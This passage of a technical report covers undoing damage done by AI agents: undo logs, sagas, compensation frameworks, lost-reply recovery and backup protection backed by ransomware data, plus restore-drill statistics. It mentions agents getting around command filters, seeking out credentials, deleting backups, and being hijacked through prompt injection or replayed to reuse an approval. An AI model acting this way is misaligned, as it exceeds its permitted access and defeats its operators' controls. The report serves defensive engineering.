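| 2. Change | Writes the new value, $25, to the product list | $25 |
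| 3. Reverse | Reads the log from the newest entry back to the oldest and restores each old value | $20 |

The database has to log the old price before changing it. If it changed the price first and crashed before logging the old one, there would be no record that the lamp used to cost $20. Reading the log backwards matters when the agent changes the same value twice. If the agent raises the price again, from $25 to $30, the log contains $20 and then $25. The database reads the log backwards, so it restores $25 and then the original $20. If it read the log forwards, it would finish at $25.

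Databases use these logs mainly to cancel transactions that haven't committed yet, and an agent's changes may commit sooner than its deployer expects. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets agents change data in SQLite, a small database system. The tool committed each change before responding to the agent, so SQLite's `ROLLBACK` command could no longer cancel it. To undo such changes, the harness has to save the old values itself.

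### Point-in-time recovery

A harness can log only the changes that pass through it, whereas point-in-time recovery covers every change to a database, whoever made it. It needs a base copy of all the data and an unbroken log of the changes since that copy was made. The log must contain the new values, because the database recovers by reapplying the changes to the copy instead of reversing them.

Suppose a server makes a base copy at midnight, and at 14:03 an agent empties the table of orders. The administrator loads the midnight copy onto a second server, which replays the log and stops at 14:02. The second server then has the orders as they stood at 14:02, and the administrator can copy them back into the live database without changing anything else. The Railway customer who lost the tables inside a database while the volume stayed intact needed this kind of recovery.

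The server can't replay past a gap in the log, and an older base copy means a longer replay. Someone also has to work out when the mistake happened. If an agent made forty wrong changes over an afternoon while staff made hundreds of correct ones, restoring to any single moment can't remove all the wrong changes and keep all the correct ones.

### Sagas

Neither method works on a system that belongs to someone else. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a chain of steps that each commit separately and each have a compensating action. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write a saga as

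*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, *C*ₙ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

where each *T* is a step and each *C* is the action that compensates for it. If the fourth step fails, the program runs *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁. Unlike in a database transaction, outsiders can see each step as soon as it commits, and they may act on it before the program compensates.

Chang and Geng's example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. Suppose the agent makes the first three bookings and then finds that the Cologne hotel is full.

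| Compensating action | Result |
|---|---|
| *C*₃: cancel the train | The railway refunds the ticket, less a fee |
| *C*₂: cancel the Berlin hotel | The hotel's system returns an error |
| *C*₁: cancel the flight to Berlin | Depends on what the program does after an error |

If the program stops at the error, the traveller still has a hotel and a flight for a trip that isn't happening. It should go on to cancel the flight, because that doesn't depend on cancelling the hotel. In other sagas, continuing after an error would make things worse. For example, if a program fails to refund a customer's balance and then closes the account, there may be nowhere left to send the refund. The program therefore needs a record of which compensating actions depend on others.

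The program should also retry the hotel cancellation, and if that keeps failing, give a person the booking number and the deadline for free cancellation, because a saga can restore an acceptable state only if its compensating actions eventually work. Putting the steps that are hardest to cancel last helps, because fewer steps can then fail after them. If the flight to Berlin were non-refundable, for example, the agent could reserve the refundable hotels first.

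### STRATUS and its undo agent

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third tries to repair it. If the repair makes things worse, an undo agent reverses it.

STRATUS works on Kubernetes, software that runs services across many machines. It keeps an undo log as a stack, where each item contains an action and the earlier state of whatever the action changed. The undo agent removes the items one by one, starting with the most recent, and restores each state. The agent follows a fixed procedure and makes no choices, which protects the undo from a language model's mistakes.

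STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by calculating how badly the system is doing:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × lost capacity

The weights *w* set how much each problem counts. A repair can have up to 20 commands, and STRATUS keeps it if severity is no higher at the end than at the start. In one example, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Customers would still experience the worse state until the undo finished.

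This works only if the undo is exact and nobody else changes the system in the meantime. STRATUS therefore rejects destructive commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The severity score could also miss some damage. If a repair deleted old customer records without setting off an alert, STRATUS would probably keep the repair.

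Chen and colleagues tested how much the undo helped on 13 simulated faults, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version of STRATUS | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retries often worked when they started from the original state, but rarely when they started from the state a failed repair had left behind. Thirteen faults is a small sample, and a newer model might need fewer retries, but the difference is large. On a second set of 18 faults, STRATUS repaired nine. That result is less impressive because in eight of the problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared after a restart.

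These were all benchmark tests. Some companies use other agents to run their cloud services, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cautions that every report of such use comes from the operator that built the agent, and none has been independently replicated.

### Compensation when the agent chooses its own steps

In an ordinary saga, a programmer writes the steps and their compensating actions in advance. Agents often choose their steps as they go, so nobody knows beforehand which steps they might have to undo.

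SagaLLM addresses this by having a language model propose a plan before the agent acts. Once the user approves the plan, SagaLLM turns it into a saga. It also records, outside the model, what has been done and which steps depend on others.

Language models can lose track of completed steps. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, models had to replan a wedding party's travel after a traffic alert at 1:00. DeepSeek R1 had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although in the original plan the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that makes this mistake can't reliably work out what to compensate for. But Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM only on four scheduling problems with no real bookings to cancel, so their results are weak evidence of whether its compensation works on actual services.

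*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its steps freely and logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the problem looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, RAC compensates for the logged calls in reverse order.

RAC must identify which tool compensates for which. A developer can supply the pairs, or an extra label in a tool's Model Context Protocol entry can name its compensation, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If RAC finds no pair, it prompts a language model to suggest one.

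On standard customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded at least 97% of the time, although handing the customer to a person could count as success. In a harder test that required real compensation, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed and the first two then had to be cancelled. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no bookings behind in two of three runs, SagaLLM did so in one, and an ordinary agent never did. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs.

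Three runs are too few to rank the systems. Perera and colleagues also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so their results may understate how well it works. But RAC is designed for this situation, and a deployer would want it to cancel two bookings every time.

If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it makes the risky assumption that the tool has no side effects. An email usually has no compensating action, so RAC could skip it and report a successful rollback. Waghmare and Sufi's rule, which puts unknown calls in R4, the irreversible class, is much safer. RAC's published procedure also stops at the first compensating action that fails, which in the Berlin example would leave the traveller with the flight.

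### A lost reply

A saga depends on knowing which steps succeeded. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this may be unclear. If an agent sends a payment and gets no reply, the payment may have failed, may have succeeded or may still be in progress. Sending it again could pay the supplier twice, but giving up could leave the supplier unpaid. Checking the account doesn't always resolve the uncertainty, because a payment that hasn't appeared yet may still go through.

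*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measured how well agents recover when a change takes effect but the reply is lost. It ran each task twice, once normally and once with the reply lost. It calculated the recovery rate using only tasks the agent completed in the normal run, so that an agent's inability to do a task wouldn't lower its recovery rate.

Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs and recovered in 46.7% of the matching faulty ones. Recovery meant finishing the task without duplicate effects, so an agent that sensibly stopped and asked for help counted as failing. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 80% of the normal runs, but with a rule of retrying after any error, they recovered in only 21% and 22% of the faulty ones. The rates are uncertain because they come from 12 different tasks, and they reflect the retry rule as much as the models' judgement.

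The timing of the fault made a big difference. Sah and colleagues tested the two commercial models on four tasks, with faults at three points.

| When the fault happened | Recovery with simple retry | Recovery when checking before a retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 75% |

If an operation is interrupted before it makes a change, the agent can retry it without harm. If the interruption comes afterwards, checking whether the change was made can prevent a duplicate. If it comes partway through, the agent may also need to clean up. In one task, an interrupted Git operation left a lock file that blocked further changes, and the checking method could not remove it.

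The best solution for lost replies was an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Many of the services in the test didn't support these keys, and the commercial models recovered only 33% of the time with those services. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12 tasks, recovery rose to 97%, with no duplicates. A deployer may gain more from choosing services that accept these keys than from switching to a better model. *UndoBench* didn't test sagas.

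Some services don't support keys. For these, Zhu and colleagues' program lists every outcome that fits the evidence and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. It might check the service, wait until an earlier request can no longer take effect, continue with unrelated steps, or hand the problem to a person.

In a test on 37 simulated cases, a complex planner and three simpler sets of rules each safely completed 28. The planner needed about 9.5 seconds of computing in total and each set of rules needed about 0.14, so the simpler rules look good enough.

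The planner's advice helped two small language models that had to choose the next action themselves. They safely completed 9 of 58 cases without the advice and 30 with it. A safety check blocked their unsafe proposals in both conditions. However, Zhu and colleagues gave the planner a full list of ways in which each service might behave, including how late a request could take effect. Deployers seldom know this about a real service, so they should expect to hand more cases to a person.

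### Restoring an agent that has already acted

Restoring an agent to an earlier point can create the same problem. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then crashes. The harness restores the agent to a point just before the transfer. The agent has no record of the payment, so it sends another $500.

An idempotency key should prevent this, but in the example the agent generates the key itself. After the restore it generates a different one, so the bank treats the second transfer as new. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

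A restore can also make a used approval usable again. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, the agent deletes it, and an employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent again holds an unused approval, which the employee can have it use to delete another customer's data. Zheng and colleagues tried this twice against a service that checked only that the approval was genuine, and it worked both times. It failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

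An agent can recover incorrectly from a failure whether it saves its progress before or after acting. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders on 96 tasks, with a failure between the action and the save each time. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 tasks, because the agent could repeat an action it had no record of. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent could skip an action that was recorded as done but never taken.

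In ordinary benchmark runs, Wu and colleagues found untracked or repeatable outside effects after only 2.3% of restores, but few of the benchmark tasks changed anything on outside services. An agent that mostly makes payments would probably have this problem much more often.

The harness should therefore create the key, store it where a restore won't affect it, and reuse it for every attempt at the same payment. Sah and colleagues calculated keys from the task and the exact arguments of the call, which gives the same key after a restart. But the key changes if the agent rewords the payment's description, so the bank may pay twice. If the agent needs to make two identical payments in one task, both get the same key and the bank ignores the second.

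*ACRFence* proposes a more flexible solution. The harness logs every irreversible call, and after a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the new call means the same thing as a logged one, the harness returns the old reply without repeating the action. If it matches none, the harness blocks the call until someone confirms that the agent should take a new course. Zheng and colleagues hadn't built this, and the small model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a working fix that makes a similar distinction.

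### Work done since the mistake

An exact restore can erase work that other people did after the mistake. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of restoring a text file. The first always restores the saved version. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third is a three-way merge like the one in Aegis OS, except that it tries to remove the agent's edit and keep everyone else's. They tested each method on four versions of a small file, and the results were the same across all four versions.

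| Later edit by someone else | Whole-file restore | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| In a different paragraph | Also erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Also erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

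The conditional restore never erased anyone's work, but it left the agent's mistake in place whenever someone else had edited the file. The merge did better because it could also repair the file when the edits were in different places, though a person had to decide when they overlapped. The merge seems the best default for text, with a conditional restore for files that a program can't merge, such as photos.

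Git has a similar problem. The usual way to undo the latest commit (a saved set of changes) is to move the project back by one commit. In Waghmare and Sufi's test, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, so moving back by one removed the colleague's commit from the project's current history and left the agent's there. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

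In one SQLite test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Waghmare and Sufi then undid the agent's action by deleting the table, which also deleted the row. The database now looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that only compared those two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

For single values, a conditional update works well. To reverse the lamp's price change, for instance, a program can run:

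`UPDATE products SET price = 20 WHERE name = 'lamp' AND price = 25`

This restores the old price only if the agent's price is still there. When Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of update, it preserved later changes to other rows and did nothing if someone had since changed the same row. However, the update can't detect that a manager has looked at the $25 price and decided to keep it.

These tests used small, artificial examples, and nobody edited the data during a restore. They show that each kind of loss can happen, but not how often it does.

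Another approach is to restore an earlier state and then redo the legitimate work. Brown and Patterson presented an email store that did this in 2003, and Chen and colleagues cite it in describing STRATUS's undo. An operator could rewind the store to a time before a problem, repair the cause, and replay what users had done since. A shop could similarly rewind its database to just before an agent's mistake and replay later customer orders without the mistake. The replay would have to avoid contacting outside services again, or it might charge customers twice. Some orders may also depend on the mistake. If a customer bought a lamp because an agent had wrongly cut its price to $2, someone has to decide whether to honour that price.

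## Protecting recovery copies and testing a restore

Snapshots, undo logs and point-in-time recovery all depend on a recovery copy that survives the mistake and can be restored. There seem to be no good figures on how many deployers of agents have such a copy. The closest evidence comes from ransomware attacks, in which malicious software encrypts an organisation's files and the attackers demand payment for the key.

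Ransomware is the best-documented test of mass recovery. It damages much of an organisation's data at once, so the victim has to restore whole systems and not just a few files. Companies rarely have to tell anyone when an administrator deletes the wrong database, but police investigate ransomware attacks, American health care providers have to report many of them to the government, and security companies survey the victims every year.

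### What victims recovered

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's yearly survey, covers 2,158 organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that ransomware had hit in the previous twelve months. Attackers encrypted data at 1,214 of them. Of these, 66% used backups to get data back and 48% paid the ransom. Respondents could give both answers, and only 2% got nothing back, so at least 16% must have done both. A company with backups may still pay because the backups are incomplete or too slow to restore. The 66% includes any organisation that used backups to get data back, even if it didn't recover everything that way.

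Sophos gives recovery times and costs only for all 2,158 victims together. Of these, 16% had fully recovered in less than a day, 55% within a week, and 83% within a month. The mean cost, excluding any ransom, was $1.70 million, well above the median of $375,000 because a few very expensive recoveries raised the mean.

These figures make restoring from backups look faster than it is. In 41% of the attacks, the victim stopped the attackers before they encrypted anything, so there may have been little to restore. If every organisation without encrypted data recovered within a week, only about a fifth of the others did. The true share is probably higher than this worst case, but a deployer shouldn't plan on 55%.

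Organisations tend to overestimate how well they will recover from an attack. Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience* (2026) reports that 90% of more than 900 surveyed security leaders were very or extremely confident that they could recover within their own time limits. Yet only 28% of ransomware attacks that encrypted data or disrupted operations ended with a full recovery. Victims got back 72% of the affected data on average, according to ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery*.

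The gap between 90% and 28% is less dramatic than it looks, because the first figure concerns speed among everyone in the survey, while the second concerns completeness among only the victims of serious attacks. An organisation that restored 99% of its data in a day would meet most people's expectations but still fall outside the 28%.

Veeam's interviews suggest why some of the confidence was misplaced. People felt ready because their organisation had plans and ran tests, even when business pressure kept the tests infrequent or unrealistic. In the full version of Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026), 57% of respondents said they tracked restore tests as a measure of readiness. One interviewee, whose company could not recover at the time, described a board member asking at the end of a practice exercise, "Wait, we don't have the ability to recover?"

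### The source of two popular figures

Sophos' *The Impact Of Compromised Backups On Ransomware Outcomes* (2024) reports a survey of 2,974 ransomware victims from January and February 2024. Of these, 94% said attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded, so attackers compromised the backups of about 54% of all victims surveyed. Articles about backups often repeat the 94% and 57% figures. Elastio's *The 2026 DBIR Makes Recovery Your Ransomware Plan*, a blog post from a company that sells backup checks, still used both in 2026, although the attacks they describe are now about two to four years old.

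Victims whose backups were compromised paid the ransom in 67% of cases, against 36% for victims whose backups stayed intact. Only 26% recovered within a week, against 46%, and their median recovery cost was $3 million, eight times that of the other group. Sophos acknowledges that these organisations may have had weaker defences in general, which would also have made recovery harder. The compromised backups therefore probably explain only part of the difference.

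The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of organisations with compromised backups that had data encrypted, with 85% in its text and 89% in its chart. The difference hardly matters here, but it is a reason to be wary of quoting the paper's other figures to the exact percentage point.

Sophos sells protection against attacks and Veeam sells backup software, so both benefit if readers worry about ransomware. An outside research firm ran Sophos' surveys, which reduces the risk of bias, but respondents were still describing their own employer's performance from memory. Such surveys can show that recovery often fails or takes weeks, even at organisations that thought they were ready, but they are too imprecise to estimate the probability that a particular backup will work.

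Estimates of the share of victims who pay vary widely. Sophos reports that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid. Elastio quotes a 2026 report from the telecoms company Verizon in which 69% of victims did not pay, and NL Digital Government reports that only 18% of victims in the Netherlands paid. The figures cover different kinds of victims in different countries, so all three could be right.

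### Police and academic records

*Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, used case files instead of a survey. The files covered attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022 that victims had reported to the Dutch police or that one incident-response company had handled. For 391 of these attacks, the files showed both the state of the backups and whether the victim paid.

| State of the backups | Victims | Share that paid |
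|---|---|---|
| Fully recoverable | 122 | 11% |
| Partly recoverable | 87 | 28% |
| Not recoverable | 78 | 58% |
| No backups | 104 | 27% |

Of the 287 victims with backups, only 122 (43%) could restore everything, and 78 could restore nothing. These two numbers are the most useful for a deployer because they come from case files and cover only victims who had backups.

Victims with useless backups paid the ransom twice as often as victims with no backups. The useless backups presumably didn't cause them to pay. Meurs and colleagues suggest that organisations with valuable data are more likely to make backups. These organisations also have the most to lose when their backups fail.

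The University of Twente's *Ransomware* (2025), a press release about Meurs' doctoral research, says that recoverable backups make payment 27 times less likely. The rates in the table, 27% and 11%, differ by a factor of only about two and a half. The figure of 27 times matches an odds ratio from the study's statistical model, which adjusts for the victim's revenue, insurance and other circumstances. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a company without backups had a 50% chance of paying, dividing its odds by 27 would leave a chance of about 3.6%, which is only about 14 times lower. Recoverable backups still had the strongest effect on the decision to pay of any factor in the model, except perhaps hiring the incident-response company, which raised the odds by almost as much.

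Japanese police figures are worse. About 95% of the organisations that ransomware hit in the first half of 2025 had backups, but only about 15% could restore their data, according to a 2025 leaflet from the Saitama Prefectural Police. An earlier Saitama police leaflet gives 90% and 26% for 2024. In both leaflets, the main reason for failed restores is that the attackers had encrypted the backups too. According to the National Police Agency's annual cyber threat report for 2025 (2026), attackers first take over an administrator's account, then search the network for important data and backups, and only then start encrypting.

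Recovery in Japan was also slower than in Sophos' survey. A leaflet from the Fukuoka Prefectural Police breaks down the recovery times of 47 victims in the first half of 2025 (its categories add up to 49). Only 12, about a quarter, recovered within a week, compared with 55% in Sophos' survey. Another 12 were still recovering when they answered. The sample is small, but it suggests that attacks victims stopped early may account for much of Sophos' 55%.

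*Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) covers 374 attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021. Only 77 of the attacks (21%) had a reported restore from backups, and the share fell from 35% in 2016 to 14% in 2021. The data come from press releases, news stories and official disclosures, which often leave out how the victim recovered, so 21% is probably too low. These omissions are less likely to explain the decline, unless victims also became less willing to talk about their backups.

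### What carries over to agents

Ransomware attackers usually get in with valid logins, which is also how an agent does its damage. Sophos found that 67% of root causes in 661 incidents its staff handled involved identity, such as stolen passwords. Attackers who control an administrator's account can delete whatever the administrator can, and so can an agent that has been given the same account.

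Untested restores are just as dangerous when an agent destroys data as when a person does, because the backup may be empty or incomplete in either case. Copying the data back also takes the same time, since that depends on the amount of data and the speed of the disks and network.

Another shared problem is that backups can copy the damage. Backups continue to run between an intrusion and its discovery, so the newest copies may include the attackers' software, as Elastio points out. *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* describes this problem for cancer clinics, where a hospital's backups of whole applications may be infected too and then quarantined under its security rules. An agent's mistake can get into backups in a similar way. If an agent corrupts customers' addresses on Monday and nobody notices until Friday, every backup since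 Monday has the wrong addresses. The deployer needs an older copy and a way to tell which one is good.

Attackers look for backups because a victim without them is more likely to pay. An ordinary agent has no such motive, so the figures of 94% and 57% can't be used to estimate how often agents will delete backups, though some have done so by accident. The figures become relevant if someone takes control of an agent through prompt injection, because the attacker can then use the agent's access.

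Ransomware also differs from an agent's mistakes in that it can involve extortion over stolen data. Some victims pay to keep attackers from publishing their files. Backups can't prevent publication, so the share of victims who pay is a poor measure of how well their backups worked.

An agent's deletion is worse than ransomware in one way, because the deployer can't buy a key to get the data back. Nearly half of the victims in Sophos' survey whose data was encrypted got some of it back by paying. After an agent's mistake, though, the deployer can usually stop the agent, cancel its credentials and start the restore, while a ransomware victim must first find out how the attackers got in and clean every affected machine. Recovery from a typical agent mistake should therefore be faster than these surveys suggest, unless the agent has destroyed several large systems.

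### Four ways to protect a recovery copy

The easiest protection is to give the backup system its own credentials. The agent's account should have no right to change or delete recovery copies, and no credential with that right should be on a machine where the agent can run a shell. If the live server sends its backups to storage, it needs a key to that storage, and the agent may find the key. The deployer can avoid keeping such a key on the live server by having a separate backup server log in and collect the data. If the live server has to send the data itself, the deployer can often give it a key that can only add new copies.

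Separate credentials fail if the agent finds an administrator's login. An immutable copy protects against this because the storage system blocks everyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting it before a set date. If that date is too early, the protection ends before anyone has noticed the damage. If it is too late, the deployer pays to store old data and may be unable to delete personal records on request. If the backup is encrypted, the deployer also needs a protected copy of the key, because making the backup immutable doesn't protect the key.

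Delayed deletion hides a deleted copy but keeps it in storage for some days so the owner can restore it. This protects against an administrator's mistakes as well as an agent's. The delay has to apply to every way of deleting a copy, including requests from programs. Railway's 48-hour window did not do this at the time of the PocketOS deletion.

An offline copy is on a disk or tape with no connection to the network, so the agent can't reach it with any credential. Both Saitama leaflets recommend keeping one. The copy is only as recent as the last time someone connected the disk or tape, and the agent may be able to reach it while it is connected. A deployer can rotate two disks so that one is always offline.

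| Protection | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | The agent deletes copies with its own login | The agent finds a more powerful login |
| Immutable copy | Anyone deletes or changes the copy before a set date | Nobody notices the damage until after that date |
| Delayed deletion | Someone deletes a copy and notices in time | The delay covers only some ways of deleting |
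| Offline copy | Anything that happens over the network | Work since the last connection is missing |

For most deployers, separate credentials and one immutable copy held by another company are probably the best place to start, since they need no daily effort. An offline copy makes most sense for data the organisation couldn't survive losing.

### GitLab's backups, January 2017

These protections keep a copy safe but can't repair a faulty one. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the company, which hosts software projects, learned this on 31 January 2017, long before AI agents were in use.

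GitLab.com ran on one live database server, and a second server held a continuously updated copy. That evening, heavy traffic caused the second server to fall behind. Engineers wiped it to copy everything over again, but the copying program hung. One of them thought that leftover files might be the cause and decided to wipe the second server once more, but ran the command on the live server by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

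On paper, GitLab had several ways to recover.

| Recovery copy | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Second database server | They had just wiped it themselves |
| Daily export to Amazon's storage service | The storage was empty |
| Daily disk snapshots by the host | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the test system | It was almost 24 hours old |
| An extra snapshot for the test system | It was about six hours old |

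The daily exports had been failing because the export program was made for version 9.2 of the database software and GitLab was running 9.6. The program stopped with an error each time, but nobody knew because the mail server rejected the system's warning emails, which lacked a required signature. Nobody had turned on the host's snapshots because everyone assumed the other backups were good enough.

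The six-hour-old snapshot existed only because an engineer had happened to take it that afternoon to try out new software on fresh data. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost a full day of work. The company still permanently lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, but the code itself was stored separately and survived.

Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test system used cheap disks that delivered only about 60 megabits per second. The copy also lacked webhooks, the settings that make GitLab notify other services, because GitLab removes them from its test system so that tests don't contact real services. The engineers had to recover the webhooks separately, using the original snapshot.

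GitLab traced the failure to nobody being responsible for testing the backups. It decided to appoint an owner, automate restore tests and take hourly snapshots. It put less effort into blocking dangerous commands, reasoning that a safer version of `rm` protects only against `rm`. The same applies to agents, which have repeatedly found other ways to do what a filter was supposed to block.

### Recovery time and recovery point

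A deployer can judge whether a restore is good enough only after deciding how much delay and loss they can accept. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable time between a failure and the system working again. The recovery point objective is the longest acceptable time between the last usable copy and the failure, since work done in that period is lost. For example, a shop with a recovery time objective of four hours and a recovery point objective of one hour accepts that a failure may close it for four hours and lose the orders from the hour before.

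GitLab's actual recovery time was about 18 hours, and its recovery point was about six hours before the deletion. With daily copies, it should have expected to lose up to 24 hours of work, and 12 on average. A shop that can't lose more than an hour of orders therefore needs a copy at least every hour, or a continuous log of changes.

Both objectives are only targets. Veeam asked its respondents how confident they were of meeting recovery time objectives, but a deployer can find out whether they will meet one only by testing a restore.

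### A restore drill in six steps

In a restore drill, someone damages a system on purpose and repairs it from the recovery copy. The steps below are ordered to avoid wasted effort, such as timing the restore of a copy that the agent can delete. Suppose an online shop wants to let an agent manage its orders without approval. The shop's order database holds 400 GB, and its objectives are the four hours and one hour above.

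The drill starts by checking that the shop has a recovery copy of everything on its list of what the agent can change. Shops are likely to remember the order database and forget things like user permissions, product photos and payment service settings. The shop then adds a marker to each item, such as an order from an invented customer, waits for the next backup and checks that every marker is in it. This would have exposed GitLab's empty storage on the first day.

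The next step is to test whether recovery copies are isolated from the agent. A tester logs in with the agent's credentials, and with any others the agent could find, and tries to delete a recovery copy made for the test, overwrite it, shorten its storage time and switch off future backups. Every attempt should fail, whether through the dashboard, the command line or the API. The tester should also delete a whole disposable volume to see whether its backups disappear with it, as they appeared to at PocketOS.

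The third step tests fidelity, which is how closely the restored system matches the original. The shop sets up a separate copy of its system and records the number of database records, the file contents and the access permissions. It lets a script or the agent damage the copy, restores it, and checks that all three match. It should also start its software and place an order, because a complete database can still fail to work with the current version of the program. The restored system must have no way to contact customers or charge cards during the test. GitLab's missing webhooks show that such precautions can make a copy incomplete, so the shop has to check separately that it can restore whatever it switched off.

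The shop can now measure the time to restore, using the full amount of data. Copying 400 GB would take almost 15 hours at the speed of GitLab's test disks and just under two hours at 500 megabits per second. Timing should start when someone raises the alarm, because people also need time to find the right copy, obtain the logins and check the result. The person who set up the backups should preferably not take part, since they may be on holiday when a real failure happens.

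To measure how much data a restore loses, the shop compares the time of the newest order in the restored database with the time of the damage. It should cause the damage shortly before the next backup is due, when the most data would be lost. If it causes the damage just after a backup, even a daily schedule will seem to meet an objective of losing no more than one hour of data.

The last step compares the undo window with the time it takes to notice damage. The window has to satisfy

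undo window > time to notice + time to start the restore

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper compares orders with bank payments once a month. The shop can't count on the agent to report a wrong refund sooner, so one could go unnoticed for 31 days, and finding the cause could take another three. A backup that the host deletes after 30 days would be gone by then, even if it had passed every other test. The shop could keep backups for 45 days, or have the bookkeeper check every week, which would also limit how many wrong refunds the agent could make.

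A drill can't fully imitate a real loss, when people are tired and customers are calling, so drill times are likely to be somewhat optimistic. A shop that restores its system in three hours and 50 minutes in a drill has little margin if its objective is four hours.

### How many drills are enough

One successful drill rules out a copy that never works, such as GitLab's exports, but the deployer has to repeat the drill to rule out a restore that fails one time in five.

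Suppose each restore drill succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* drills all succeed is then *r*ⁿ. If *r* were 0.95, the chance of 59 successes in 59 drills would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and a lower *r* would make it smaller. So after 59 drills without a failure, the deployer can claim with 95% confidence that restores work at least 95% of the time. With 58 drills, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly above the usual limit of 5%.

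| Clean drills in a row | Reliability the deployer can claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The confidence level describes how often the method leads to a false claim. If deployers with restores less than 95% reliable each ran 59 drills, at most 5% of them would pass every drill and wrongly claim at least 95% reliability. The confidence level does not mean this particular restore has a 95% chance of being reliable.

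The result for a single drill looks far too low because the calculation ignores everything else the deployer knows. A widely used database with a standard backup tool deserves more trust than a script someone wrote last week, even if both have passed one drill. But the table is a useful warning against claims such as "we test our backups every quarter, and they have never failed". Five years of quarterly tests is 20 drills, which support a claim of only 86%. Reaching 59 drills would take almost 15 years.

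An automated program can complete 59 drills in about two months by restoring last night's backup to a spare server every morning and running the fidelity checks. The program should send a message after every success, and someone should get an alarm if the message doesn't arrive. GitLab's system sent a message only after a failure, so when the emails bounced, a failure looked the same as a success.

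A deployer who wants to claim 95% reliability while allowing for one failed drill has to plan 93 drills from the start, and at least 92 must succeed. It would be wrong to dismiss a failure as bad luck and leave it out of the count. If the deployer finds the cause and repairs it, the system has changed, so the count begins again.

### Drills that don't count

The calculation assumes that each drill could fail independently of the others. If the shop restores the same backup 59 times, it learns very little about whether tomorrow's will restore. If it restores six different backups about ten times each, the cautious approach is to count six drills, which support a claim of only about 61%.

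Drills can also share a hidden condition that makes them all succeed or fail together. They may all take place at night, when the network is quiet, or always use the same small table, or depend on the one employee who knows the password. The shop can reduce this problem by choosing the backup, the type of damage and the time at random, and by having different people do the manual part. It should also run an occasional full drill in addition to the daily automatic ones, because the time needed to restore one table is a poor guide to how long the whole database would take.

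Old results stop counting when a relevant part of the system changes, though usually not all the steps have to be repeated.

| Change | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool or credential | Coverage and isolation |
| The shop starts using a new database or storage service | All six for that service |
| Someone updates the database or backup software | Coverage, fidelity and time to restore |
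| The amount of data doubles | Time to restore |
| Someone changes the backup schedule | Data lost since the last copy |
| Someone shortens the storage time or checks the accounts less often | Undo window |

The isolation test is worth repeating when the agent moves to a new version of its language model, because the agent may then find a credential that it never looked for with the old one. The change doesn't affect whether a backup works.

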